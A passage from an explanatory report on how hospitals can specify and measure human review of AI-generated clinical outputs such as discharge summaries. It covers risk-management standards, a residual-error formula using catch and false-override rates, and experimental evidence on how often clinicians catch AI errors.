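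The record should hold the original output, the final version and the reason for any clinically important change. An edit alone doesn't show whether the clinician was correcting an error. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians revise names, doses and test details, but they also turn paragraphs into bullet lists and move text between sections.

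The field for conditions in which review is not expected to work is the easiest to leave blank, because filling it in means admitting that the safeguard has gaps. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, describes automation bias as strongest under time pressure and when the system has been accurate before. It also describes a tendency to treat the absence of an alert or a low risk score as reassurance. For a sepsis tool, the entry might be that review doesn't cover patients below the alert threshold, who need another safeguard.

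### Finding the entries

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, have methods for filling in these fields. The main standard for medical devices is IEC 62366-1, which covers usability engineering. BSI (2026), the British standards body, describes it as the normative part of its series, focused on safety, while the companion report offers only guidance. *Usability Engineering and Risk Management* (Behrenbruch, 2023) lists steps that include describing the intended use, analysing risks, writing use scenarios and specifying the user interface. Formative evaluation then takes place while the design can still change, and summative evaluation is done on the finished product.

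Guidance on applying the standard to AI is still being developed. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), written by specialists from Siemens, Philips and other companies, gives step-by-step advice, and BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices* proposes an official part on the subject.

A team would begin with task analysis, which breaks the job into the steps people take now. Habli and colleagues give the example of ambulance call handlers, who miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests. If the handlers' difficulty is slurred speech or a bad phone line, a developer could help with software that cleans up the sound and leaves the judgment to them, rather than software that recognises the arrests for them.

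Task analysis can also reveal checks that happen as a by-product of other work. A doctor who writes a discharge summary from scratch has to open the drug chart to copy the list. Once the software supplies the list, she no longer needs to open the chart, and a check disappears without anyone deciding to drop it.

Use-related risk analysis looks for such losses. The team asks what the user could get wrong at each step and traces each error to the harm it could cause. In Benkana Interfaces' *Human Factors / Usability Engineering Activity Plan* (2026), a consultancy's outline, this work produces a set of hazardous scenarios, a list of critical tasks and an interface specification that contains the risk controls. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, points to risks that arise when the user's role changes, and a doctor's role changes in this way when they move from writing to checking.

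Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues identify seven key risks in their guide, *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which TU Dresden (2026) lists as a publication in NEJM AI. The summary in *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*, from the team's own institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, mentions misread outputs, misplaced trust, automation bias, loss of skill, stress, use beyond the original purpose and errors after system changes. The team asks manufacturers to define who the users are, where they work, and which tasks belong to people and which to the system. These recommendations draw on standards, published research and expert discussions, and the team has not yet tested them on actual devices.

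Simulated use shows whether the entries are realistic. In the procedure in EMPIANA's *UUX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte* (2026), a tester shows the user a result, watches her interpret it, notes any errors and then interviews her about the cause. Users need to understand the tool as well as know how to operate it. For a sepsis tool, Emergo by UL wants manufacturers to check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert. The test outputs should include some planted errors.

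A simulation may miss over-reliance, which IMDRF warns may develop over time and not show up in testing or early use. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* cites a review in which such effects influenced as many as 6–11% of user decisions, and attributes them partly to the algorithm's accuracy and to users adapting to the device, causes that a better screen won't fix. The team therefore also needs to watch clinicians at work. It may find that they use a shared computer next to a ringing phone, although the specification assumes they have quiet minutes.

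### Leaving room for professional judgment

None of these methods can produce step-by-step instructions for professional judgment. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, contrasts transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, with deciding what is relevant and what a clinician can safely omit. A hospital can specify the conditions in which a doctor weighs a patient's fear of surgery against a scan result, but not how she weighs them.

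One condition is that the clinician has information independent of the tool. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people come to treat an automated output as a substitute for their own search, and identifies fluent text from a language model as especially persuasive. That is a good reason for the clinician to note her own view before seeing the tool's output.

The clinician also needs time in the rota and real authority to disagree with the AI. Habli and colleagues observe that when something goes wrong, people seem to blame the clinician even if she was stopping the AI from doing something non-standard. A hospital could state in writing that doctors may reject an output without asking permission, and that managers won't hold a reasoned disagreement against them.

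Recording reasons then helps to separate justified departures from mistakes. Four options would probably cover most cases:

- The output doesn't match the record.
- The clinician knows something that the tool didn't.
- The patient wants something else.
- The clinician weighs the same facts differently.

A doctor whose patient refused an antibiotic would record the patient's wishes, while a doctor who simply disliked a good recommendation would have to record that she weighed the same facts differently. A colleague could then see which case to discuss with her, although the record wouldn't prove her wrong.

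People can invent reasons afterwards, and if doctors had to pick a reason from a menu for every edit, they would learn to click the top option. In the head-scan example, Gaube and colleagues have radiologists document only clinically significant discrepancies, which seems a sensible limit.

### A one-page specification for discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital uses software to draft discharge summaries from the electronic record. The patient's GP will rely on the summary to continue treatment. In Great Britain a tool like this can fall outside device regulation, so the hospital may have to write the specification itself.

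A written description of the clinician's role would start with the errors that such tools make. Omissions appear to be common. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians checked possible omissions that software had flagged in 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays, and in 24 of the accounts they both confirmed at least one that mattered clinically. However, they often disagreed. Of the 250 possible omissions, 141 were considered meaningful by at least one clinician, but only 71 by both.

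Other errors are hard to spot because they look plausible. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, 12 of the 19 hallucinations were outdated information presented as current. Only six were fabrications, but the researchers rated five of them as major. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found 11 instances of invented outpatient follow-up and two in which the software presented an interim plan as final. One AI summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as severe.

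The hospital's page might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | A doctor who saw the patient on a ward round in the last two days and has practised on drafts with known errors. During a doctor's first month, a senior colleague also signs. |
| Point of review | After the pharmacist finalises the drug list and before the patient leaves. The software can't send an unapproved draft. |
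| Information | Before opening the draft, the doctor writes down up to five facts that the GP must know. She then sees the draft beside the drug chart, latest results and last ward-round note, with dated links to the sources. |
| Time | Eight minutes, or fifteen for stays of more than ten days, reserved in the rota. One patient at a time. |
| Errors to detect | Missing key facts. Wrong drugs, doses or allergies. Old values or interim plans presented as current. Diagnoses, procedures or appointments with no source in the record. Changes in severity. |
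| Actions | Edit the draft, reject it and write by hand, consult a senior doctor or pharmacist, or report a fault. The lead consultant can suspend the tool. |
| Record | The draft, the final version, the reviewer's name, the time spent, and a reason for each clinically important change. |
| Review not expected to work | The doctor hasn't met the patient, has less than five minutes or can't open the sources. The summary then waits for a doctor who meets the conditions, and the ward phones the GP about anything urgent. Review also won't reliably catch errors already in the record, so the pharmacist checks the drug history separately. |

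The doctor's list of facts is adapted from *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), which evaluates AI summaries against key facts clinicians define. Here the doctor makes the list before she reads the draft, because a fluent summary could make it harder to remember what is missing.

In an invented example, doctors stop a patient's blood thinner after a bleed on the third day, but the draft summary still lists it. The reviewing doctor compares the draft with the chart and notices the discrepancy. She realises the GP would probably renew the prescription, decides the draft must change, and deletes the drug. She records that the draft didn't match the chart. If the error had remained, the hospital could ask whether the chart was open, whether she had noticed the drug but assumed the GP would query it, or whether somebody had already sent the summary.

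The hospital can also test each row. It could ask doctors to review drafts with planted errors on a ward computer, with the usual interruptions, and see which errors they find in eight minutes. How many they must find depends on how much risk the review must remove. If they catch wrong doses but miss outdated values, the hospital could allow more time or make the dates stand out on the screen. It could also have the software block outdated values instead of relying on doctors to catch them.

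### Does a specification turn judgment into a checklist?

Doctors might reasonably dislike this page. A list of errors may encourage them to look for those errors and then stop, and documenting their reasons takes attention away from the patient. Even a long list leaves a lot to interpretation. *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) turned a framework for discharge documentation into 46 questions and had 11 language models apply them to 50 summaries. Average completeness ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%, depending on the model. The best models agreed only moderately with clinicians, and all of them struggled to recognise ambiguous documentation. These results may not apply to doctors, but the two clinicians in *OmitEHR* also disagreed about what a summary should contain.

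However, most of the page constrains the hospital rather than the doctor. The hospital has to give her the eight minutes, put the drug chart next to the draft and let her reject the draft. She still decides whether a fall on the ward matters enough to tell the GP. Gaube and colleagues treat the bullet points in their template as examples rather than a complete checklist, and a hospital can do the same with its error types. The doctor should correct any error she finds, and the list covers only the ones the hospital is counting on her to find. Without the page she would probably be held responsible anyway, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

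The objection is still a good reason to keep the specification short, and a hospital can test it by planting some errors of kinds that aren't on the list. If doctors with the list catch fewer of these errors than doctors without it, the list has narrowed their attention, and the hospital should rewrite or drop it.

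## How much risk can human review remove?

A hospital with a good written specification still doesn't know how much protection human review gives. A doctor with eight minutes and the drug chart beside her may correct nearly all the wrong doses in an AI-drafted discharge summary, or half of them. The safety case needs a figure for the proportion of errors corrected, so that someone can decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable.

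Medical device manufacturers usually make that decision under the risk management standard ISO 14971. They identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, add controls, and then judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

### Where review ranks among risk controls

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures to the device or its manufacture, and only then rely on safety information and, where appropriate, user training. The MHRA ranks warnings low, in line with this order.

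One hazard is that a discharge summary lists a drug the doctors have stopped. In a safer design, the software would copy the drug list from the pharmacist's final chart rather than write its own. As a protective measure, it could compare the draft with the chart and block any summary that doesn't match. An instruction in the manual for the doctor to check the drugs is safety information.

Human review is hard to place in this order. If the software holds each summary until a doctor approves it, the hold is a protective measure, but the doctor may still approve the summary without reading it. The manufacturer influences how she reviews it mainly through the screen, the manual and the training. The manufacturer can fairly count the hold as a risk control, but it needs separate evidence that doctors correct errors in the summaries.

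The order of preference among controls doesn't show how much risk each one removes. A review that catches 80% of errors removes more risk than an automatic check that catches 10%. The argument for preferring design is that software that copies the chart works equally well at any hour, whereas a human reviewer may tire.

Controls can also create risks. Hardian Health's *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971* explains that manufacturers have to assess each control for the risk it introduces. Its example is an override function, which may prevent one harm while causing workflow or cognitive problems elsewhere. The consultancy has seen teams assume that a human in the loop automatically reduces risk. But a doctor who can override the tool may replace a correct output with a wrong one, so a safety case has to count the errors that review introduces as well as those it corrects.

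### What ISO's machine-learning guidance adds

In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). It excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The maker of a discharge summary tool built on a language model can still follow ISO 14971, but has to work out how to apply it to machine learning without this guidance.

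Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026) reproduces part of the specification's introduction, according to which the specification adds advice but no new requirements for the devices it covers. The introduction separates the acceptance criteria for a device from the criteria for acceptable risk. An image reader could therefore reach its target sensitivity while the risk to patients is still too high, for instance because radiologists reject many of its correct findings. Manufacturers should also set the acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results don't influence them. The same practice would suit human review, because a team that measures a catch rate of 62% before deciding what is acceptable will be tempted to settle on 60%.

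The final draft from ISO (2025) describes devices that can generate treatment options, select the best one and carry it out with little or no direct action by the user, "but only with human oversight". Like the FDA's category of supervised action, this condition doesn't distinguish careful oversight from careless oversight. The draft's annex on autonomy is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

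### The manufacturer's part and the hospital's part

ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers, but a manufacturer can't control how a ward organises its reviews. England has two further standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Both require a clinical safety officer. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that under DCB0129 the manufacturer produces a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. Under DCB0160 the hospital then assesses the risks of using the system locally, including changes to workflow and training.

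The two standards are connected by what NHS England calls transferred risk controls. The manufacturer identifies these controls and must tell the hospital about each one, and the hospital must assess and implement it. Having a clinician review every draft is a likely example. If the manufacturer assumed eight minutes of undisturbed reading and the ward can offer only three, the hospital should notice the mismatch during its DCB0160 assessment.

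Shahidipour points out that a manufacturer's ISO 14971 files are proprietary, so the manufacturer must disclose the residual risks in the manual or labelling but needn't share its reasoning. It must give the hospital its DCB0129 report, though, so the hospital can find out what the manufacturer expected of the reviewer, at least where DCB0129 applies. That standard covers medical device software that is part of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker inside electronic prescribing. It doesn't cover software embedded in a physical device, or a stand-alone software device outside any health IT system, even when the NHS uses it.

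NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the present versions of these standards, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty than Shahidipour's description of DCB0160 as mandatory suggests. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can carry a duty to comply, and a further change in February 2026 allows that duty to extend to IT providers.

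NHS England also acknowledges that the present standards don't adequately address AI and ambient voice technology. Participants in its 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep mandatory requirements and asked for stronger monitoring after a system goes live. The consultation on the standards ran until 11 September 2026 (NHS Digital, *Clinical Risk Management*). Until new versions appear, a hospital can formally comply with DCB0160 by recording "clinician reviews output" as a control, and has to decide for itself what evidence to ask for.

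### The argument for relying on review

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that review reduces the stopped-drug hazard to an acceptable level. It could make the claim testable by writing, "When ward doctors review AI-drafted summaries under the conditions in the specification, no more than 20 in 10,000 go out with a stopped drug listed as current, with 95% confidence, during the tool's first year." The limit here is invented, but stating a specific one makes it possible to prove the claim wrong.

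The claim depends on several smaller ones. Each needs its own evidence, including evidence against the rebuttal it is open to.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews every summary before anyone acts on it | System logs, and a test that the software can't release an unapproved draft | Nurses can open the draft and work from it before approval |
| The doctor has the time and information in the specification | Observation on the ward, rota data, a check that the links to the drug chart work | The observers came on a quiet day |
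| She corrects at least the required share of wrong drug lists | A test with realistic errors, in which doctors don't know which drafts contain them | The planted errors were easier to see than the software's own |
| She rarely turns a correct list into a wrong one | The same test, with correct drafts included | The assessors counted justified changes as mistakes, or the reverse |
| The errors that remain are few and mild enough | The software's local error rate, combined with the test results and compared with a limit set in advance | The remaining errors include most of the dangerous ones |
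| The results still hold months later | Repeated measurement in routine use | The supplier has updated the software since the test |

The hospital needs evidence for every row. Even if doctors correct 95% of wrong lists in a test, their review won't protect patients if nurses act on the drafts first. A manufacturer could supply much of the evidence for the third and fourth rows before sale, but only the hospital can supply it for the second. The last row is a particular problem with AI because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, many applications run on models that other companies maintain and may update without the system owner's control.

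Writing down the rebuttals is worthwhile because it gives critics of the tool specific objections to examine. A team that wants to introduce a tool will look for evidence that supports the claim. It is less likely to think of the nurse who opens the draft early unless the form has a column for rebuttals.

### The AI Clinician

An early published argument of this kind, about the AI Clinician, shows how much can be established without evidence about the reviewer. The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the actions that earn the highest total reward. The developers trained it on past patient records and based the reward on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

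Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the safety of an AI system for sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used the AMLAS method, which traces hazards in the clinical setting to safety requirements for the machine-learning part. The study covers some stages of that method and is not a complete safety case. Since experts don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, the researchers used clinical opinion and the literature to define four decisions that looked clearly dangerous. They then used a large intensive care database to count how often clinicians had made those decisions.

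| Hazardous decision | Situations in which it could arise | Share in which clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluids, despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure (a rough sign of too little fluid) | 661 | 53.8% |
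| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than the clinicians in three of the four scenarios, though in the third, with only 661 situations, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then changed the reward to deduct 30 points for each hazardous decision and retrained the system. Across 984,269 data points, the clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, about 12% fewer than the clinicians.

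Retraining the system is risk control by design, which comes first in ISO 14971's order of priority, because nobody has to catch a dose that the software no longer recommends. The improvement was modest, and the researchers measured it on their training data. The retrained system still chose a hazardous option at 1.9% of the data points.

That 1.9% is not the AI's error rate. The four scenarios don't cover every way a recommendation can be wrong, and Festor and colleagues name some omissions, such as giving fluids rapidly to a patient with heart failure. Some decisions that met the definition may also have been right. Doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a bleed around the brain, and some patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably receiving end-of-life care. The same caution applies to the clinicians' figures, since a doctor may tolerate low blood pressure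 in a patient who is otherwise fairly well.

No clinician saw the recommendations, which is the important gap for the argument about review. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and want practitioners at the bedside to assess the tool before wide use. Several of them later tested that step in a simulated ward, where doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Neither figure measures whether the doctor's own dose was right.

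### Counting the errors that remain

A safety case needs three rates to combine the evidence about the software with the evidence about the reviewer. The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs for which the clinician still makes the right decision. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the clinician overrides with a wrong decision.

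A decision can be wrong after review in two ways. Either the AI was wrong and the clinician didn't put it right, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all decisions, or the AI was right and she spoiled it, which happens in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. The residual error, *R*, is the sum:

R = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here are two cases with invented rates, each covering 10,000 decisions. The second tool makes half as many errors as the first, but its reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

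| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 2% | 1% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 80% | 40% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong outputs, and so errors without review | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that the clinician corrects | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs that remain | 40 | 60 |
| Right outputs that the clinician spoils | 49 | about 50 |
| **Errors after review** | **89** | **about 110** |

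With the first tool, review cuts the errors from 200 to 89. With the second, it raises them from 100 to about 110. So a hospital that replaced the first tool with the second would end up with more errors, even though the second tool is more accurate. If the false override rate stayed at 0.5%, the switch would reduce errors only if doctors caught more than 60.5% of the new tool's errors. The formula shows how far the catch rate can fall before the benefit disappears. It doesn't depend on whether reviewers relax as software improves, though there are reasons to expect them to.

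Review helps when *R* is smaller than *e*, which means that the clinician corrects more errors than she adds:

ec > (1 − e)f, or c > f(1 − e)/e

The catch rate has to exceed 24.5% for the first tool, and 80% is well above that. The second tool requires a catch rate above 49.5%, so 40% is too low. The required rate rises as the software improves because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. At an AI error rate of 0.4%, with the same false override rate, the required catch rate would be about 125%, so even a reviewer who caught every error would do more harm than good by this count.

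Doctors also wrongly override correct outputs, which limits what better vigilance can achieve. Suppose the hospital accepts no more than 50 errors per 10,000 with the first tool. Its doctors already introduce 49, so they would have to catch 99.5% of the AI's errors. If the hospital could lower the false override rate to 0.1%, their present catch rate of 80% would be just enough. Finding out why doctors reject good outputs may therefore be more useful than urging them to look harder for bad ones.

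A rejected output, like an override in a software log, isn't necessarily a mistake by the doctor. If the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped in the sepsis simulation had all led to wrong doses, review of the first tool would create more than 2,800 errors per 10,000 recommendations and catch at most 200. But many of those doctors probably chose another acceptable dose.

"Without review" means that each output goes straight into care, which few hospitals would consider for a discharge summary. Clinicians who don't have the tool may be a more natural comparison. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often have to argue that an AI system is no worse than existing practice, even though nobody formally certified that practice as safe. If doctors make 150 errors per 10,000 summaries written by hand, both tools are an improvement, even the second, whose reviewers do net harm. A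 hospital using the second tool might therefore keep it and fix the review.

### Why the catch rate has to come from wrong outputs

Doctors' overall accuracy is probably a poor estimate of their catch rate. Doctors who are right in 90% of cases on their own would catch about 90% of the AI's errors only if those errors fell at random among easy and hard cases. They probably don't, because some findings, such as a faint bleed on a blurred scan, are difficult for software and radiologists alike.

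In another invented set of 10,000 cases, 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. Working alone, doctors are right in 95% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. The AI makes 200 errors, 40 in easy cases and 160 in hard ones. If the doctors do as well on these as on other cases of the same difficulty, they will catch 38 of the 40 errors in easy cases and 72 of the 160 in hard ones. That is 110 of the 200 errors, or 55%. A safety case that assumed a 90% catch rate would predict 20 missed errors, but the doctors would miss 90.

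Even the 55% figure holds only if doctors judge each case as they would on their own. In most reviews they have already seen the AI's answer, so automation bias can make them more likely to accept a plausible error, although a bizarre one can make them more cautious. Their performance without the tool can't show which effect is stronger, so experiments on catch rates have to show doctors the actual outputs. Catch rates also depend on the type of error. The unsafe recommendations in the sepsis simulation were extreme doses, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the share that doctors stopped.

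Overall accuracy is no better as a substitute for the catch rate. A doctor who approves every output from the first tool unread makes the right decision 98% of the time, but her catch rate is zero. The catch rate is also hard to measure because only about 20 in 1,000 outputs from that tool would be wrong, so even a fairly large audit may contain too few errors to measure it well.

The catch rate should also count errors that no one reviews, such as the patients a sepsis tool fails to flag. Suppose a tool raises 100 false alarms and misses 100 patients. Nurses recognise 80 of the false alarms but review none of the missed patients. They catch 80% of the errors they review, but only 40% of all the tool's errors.

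### Equal counts, unequal harm

The formula counts a misspelt clinic name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. ISO 14971's definition of risk includes severity, so a safety case has to account for how severe the errors are as well as how many there are.

Suppose the first tool's 200 wrong outputs include 20 that could seriously harm a patient and 180 minor ones. Doctors on one ward correct 156 of the minor errors and 4 of the serious ones, while doctors on another correct 142 and 18. Both wards have a catch rate of 80%, but the first leaves 16 serious errors in place and the second leaves 2. The first ward's result is quite possible if doctors can see minor errors in the draft but have to open the drug chart to find a serious one.

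Severity can also change the verdict on whether review helps. If an average AI error does *s* times as much harm as an average error that the clinician introduces, and she is equally good at catching mild and severe ones, the condition becomes:

c > f(1 − e)/(e × s)

With the second tool, review adds about ten errors per 10,000. But if the AI's errors are ten times as harmful as the clinician's, the catch rate she needs falls from 49.5% to about 5%, well below her actual 40%. Review then reduces harm even though it adds errors. Review can also increase harm while reducing errors, because a doctor who rejects one correct warning about a severe allergy may do more harm than she prevents by correcting a month of wrong dates.

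The weak point is *s*, because harm has no standard unit. Physicians in the study of ambient scribes rated errors from 0 to 5, but a 4 on such a scale isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so multiplying the scores can give a precise number that means little. A hospital would do better to set a separate limit for each serious hazard. It might allow dozens of formatting errors per 10,000 summaries but almost no cases of a stopped blood thinner listed as current, and then measure separately how often reviewers catch the blood thinner errors.

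## How often do clinicians catch AI errors?

In experiments, clinicians have corrected from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of an AI tool's wrong outputs. The tasks, clinicians and errors differ too much for a hospital to use a single catch rate from this research in its safety case. But it can use the studies that most resemble its own use of a tool to see which assumptions would be too optimistic.

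In most of these studies the researchers planted the errors, so they had enough wrong outputs to count and knew the right answer to every case. But their choice of which errors to plant, and how many, affects the result.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025),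 the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they cover all six cases, and the second group received sound advice in three of them. If the second group did as well on those three cases as the first group did overall (90.5%), its doctors were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, which would produce its overall average of 76.1%. The adjusted difference in first-choice diagnoses was larger, at 18.3 points, and the same calculation with that figure gives about 54%.

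The catch rate was probably between 54% and 62%, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Some of the correct diagnoses presumably came from doctors who never saw the wrong advice and so had no error to catch.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show that training doesn't work, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. Sánchez (2026) makes this point in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial does show that a hospital can't treat a 20-hour course as proof that its doctors will reject bad advice.

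### Errors in drafts

A doctor who reviews a draft has a different task, since the text is already written and she only has to approve it. Biro and colleagues ran a simulation in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

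Doctors in a simulation don't know the patients. A GP who has treated someone for ten years might notice at once that a reply recommends a drug the patient can't take. But the same GP may have sixty messages to answer before lunch, so it's hard to say whether she would catch more or fewer errors in her own practice.

Reviewers of dictated notes have done far better. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures seem to be the shares of notes with at least one such error, in which case reviewers corrected about 88% of the faulty notes. Speech recognition garbles words, which often makes a sentence look wrong, while a language model's mistakes tend to appear in good prose. In simulations of the newer tools, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, but clinically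 significant errors remained.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in routine care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. Clinicians kept out at most 48, or 42%. That is an upper limit because some of the 48 may have been left out for reasons unrelated to review. The figures don't show how many of the 67 affected a patient.

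### Errors that the software made on its own

In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) studied people using AI without planting any errors in its output. They invited five patients with thyroid nodules (lumps in a gland in the neck) to a hospital in Copenhagen and had 20 people scan all five. Eight of the operators were final-year medical students, three were junior doctors with a little ultrasound experience, and nine were senior trainees who used ultrasound every week.

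Each operator had ten minutes per patient. She scanned the nodule and classified it herself, then ran S-Detect, a program in the ultrasound machine that labels a nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". After seeing the label, she classified the nodule again. The researchers derived a biopsy recommendation from each classification and compared it with the consensus of three experts.

S-Detect was right about the nodule 71.3% of the time on average, but it recognised the only cancer in 15% of scans. The operators' biopsy recommendations were right in 69.8% of cases before they saw S-Detect's label and 69.3% afterwards. They changed their recommendation in 11 of the 90 cases the researchers could analyse, four times from wrong to right and seven times from right to wrong. Students made seven of the changes, juniors three, and seniors one.

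The results don't yield a catch rate, because S-Detect assessed whether a nodule was cancerous, while the operator had to decide whether to biopsy it. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, although only one had cancer, because the guidelines go by a nodule's size and appearance. S-Detect could therefore correctly label a nodule benign and still persuade an operator to drop a biopsy that the experts wanted. One patient had a large benign nodule that needed a biopsy under the guidelines. S-Detect labelled it correctly in 90% of scans, and four of the 11 changes concerned her, so the seven cases can't simply be counted as failures to catch an AI error.

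The operator also affected how often the software was wrong. With the same patients and machines, S-Detect's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe and chose the image to analyse. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, therefore distinguish live scanning from experiments in which doctors read stored images. The formula for residual error treats the AI error rate and the catch rate as separate quantities, but an unskilled operator using a tool like S-Detect could raise the first and lower the second.

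The trial's hundred scans of five patients can show how operators vary, but they include only one cancer, and the three juniors are too few to generalize from. Still, it is one of the few tests to use both live patients and the software's own mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, found no experiment that deliberately gave them wrong suggestions during a live scan.

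### When the AI continues after a correction

Some systems make a series of recommendations during a patient's stay. If a doctor rejects one, the next may repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues tested how the AI responded to being corrected. The researchers found the errors themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often clinicians notice them.

Researchers replayed 300 cases in stages, so that the AI had only the information available at each point. In 150 cases where a system had made a mistake, they compared several kinds of feedback. A bare rejection, which only told the system to reconsider, fixed the mistake by the next stage in 24.8% of cases. A full correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the reason, fixed it in 73.6%. But a new, unrelated problem that could harm the patient appeared within two stages after 30.2% of the full corrections, compared with 19.7%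 of the bare rejections. Only 39.6% of the full corrections fixed the mistake without a new hazard appearing.

A doctor who rejects a recommendation and treats the patient herself has still protected the patient, whatever the software does next. The results matter for systems that act on their own between reviews, where a hospital that counted every rejection as a caught error would overstate how much protection it had.

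Chen and colleagues also asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 errors. The raters' agreement on whether an error carried moderate or severe potential harm was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes a separate catch rate for serious errors hard to interpret, since two hospitals could watch the same reviewers and report quite different rates because their assessors disagree about which errors are serious.

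### Earlier experiments with mammograms

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

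Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced readers 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how the same readers would have rated the scans without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping them rather than wrong suggestions misleading them.

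A smaller study in Sánchez's review does include that comparison. Ten NHS screening readers examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. So the readers could find most of these cancers, but the AI made them less likely to. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Still, the result casts some doubt on the hope that radiologists will keep looking just as hard at the parts of a scan that the software leaves unmarked.

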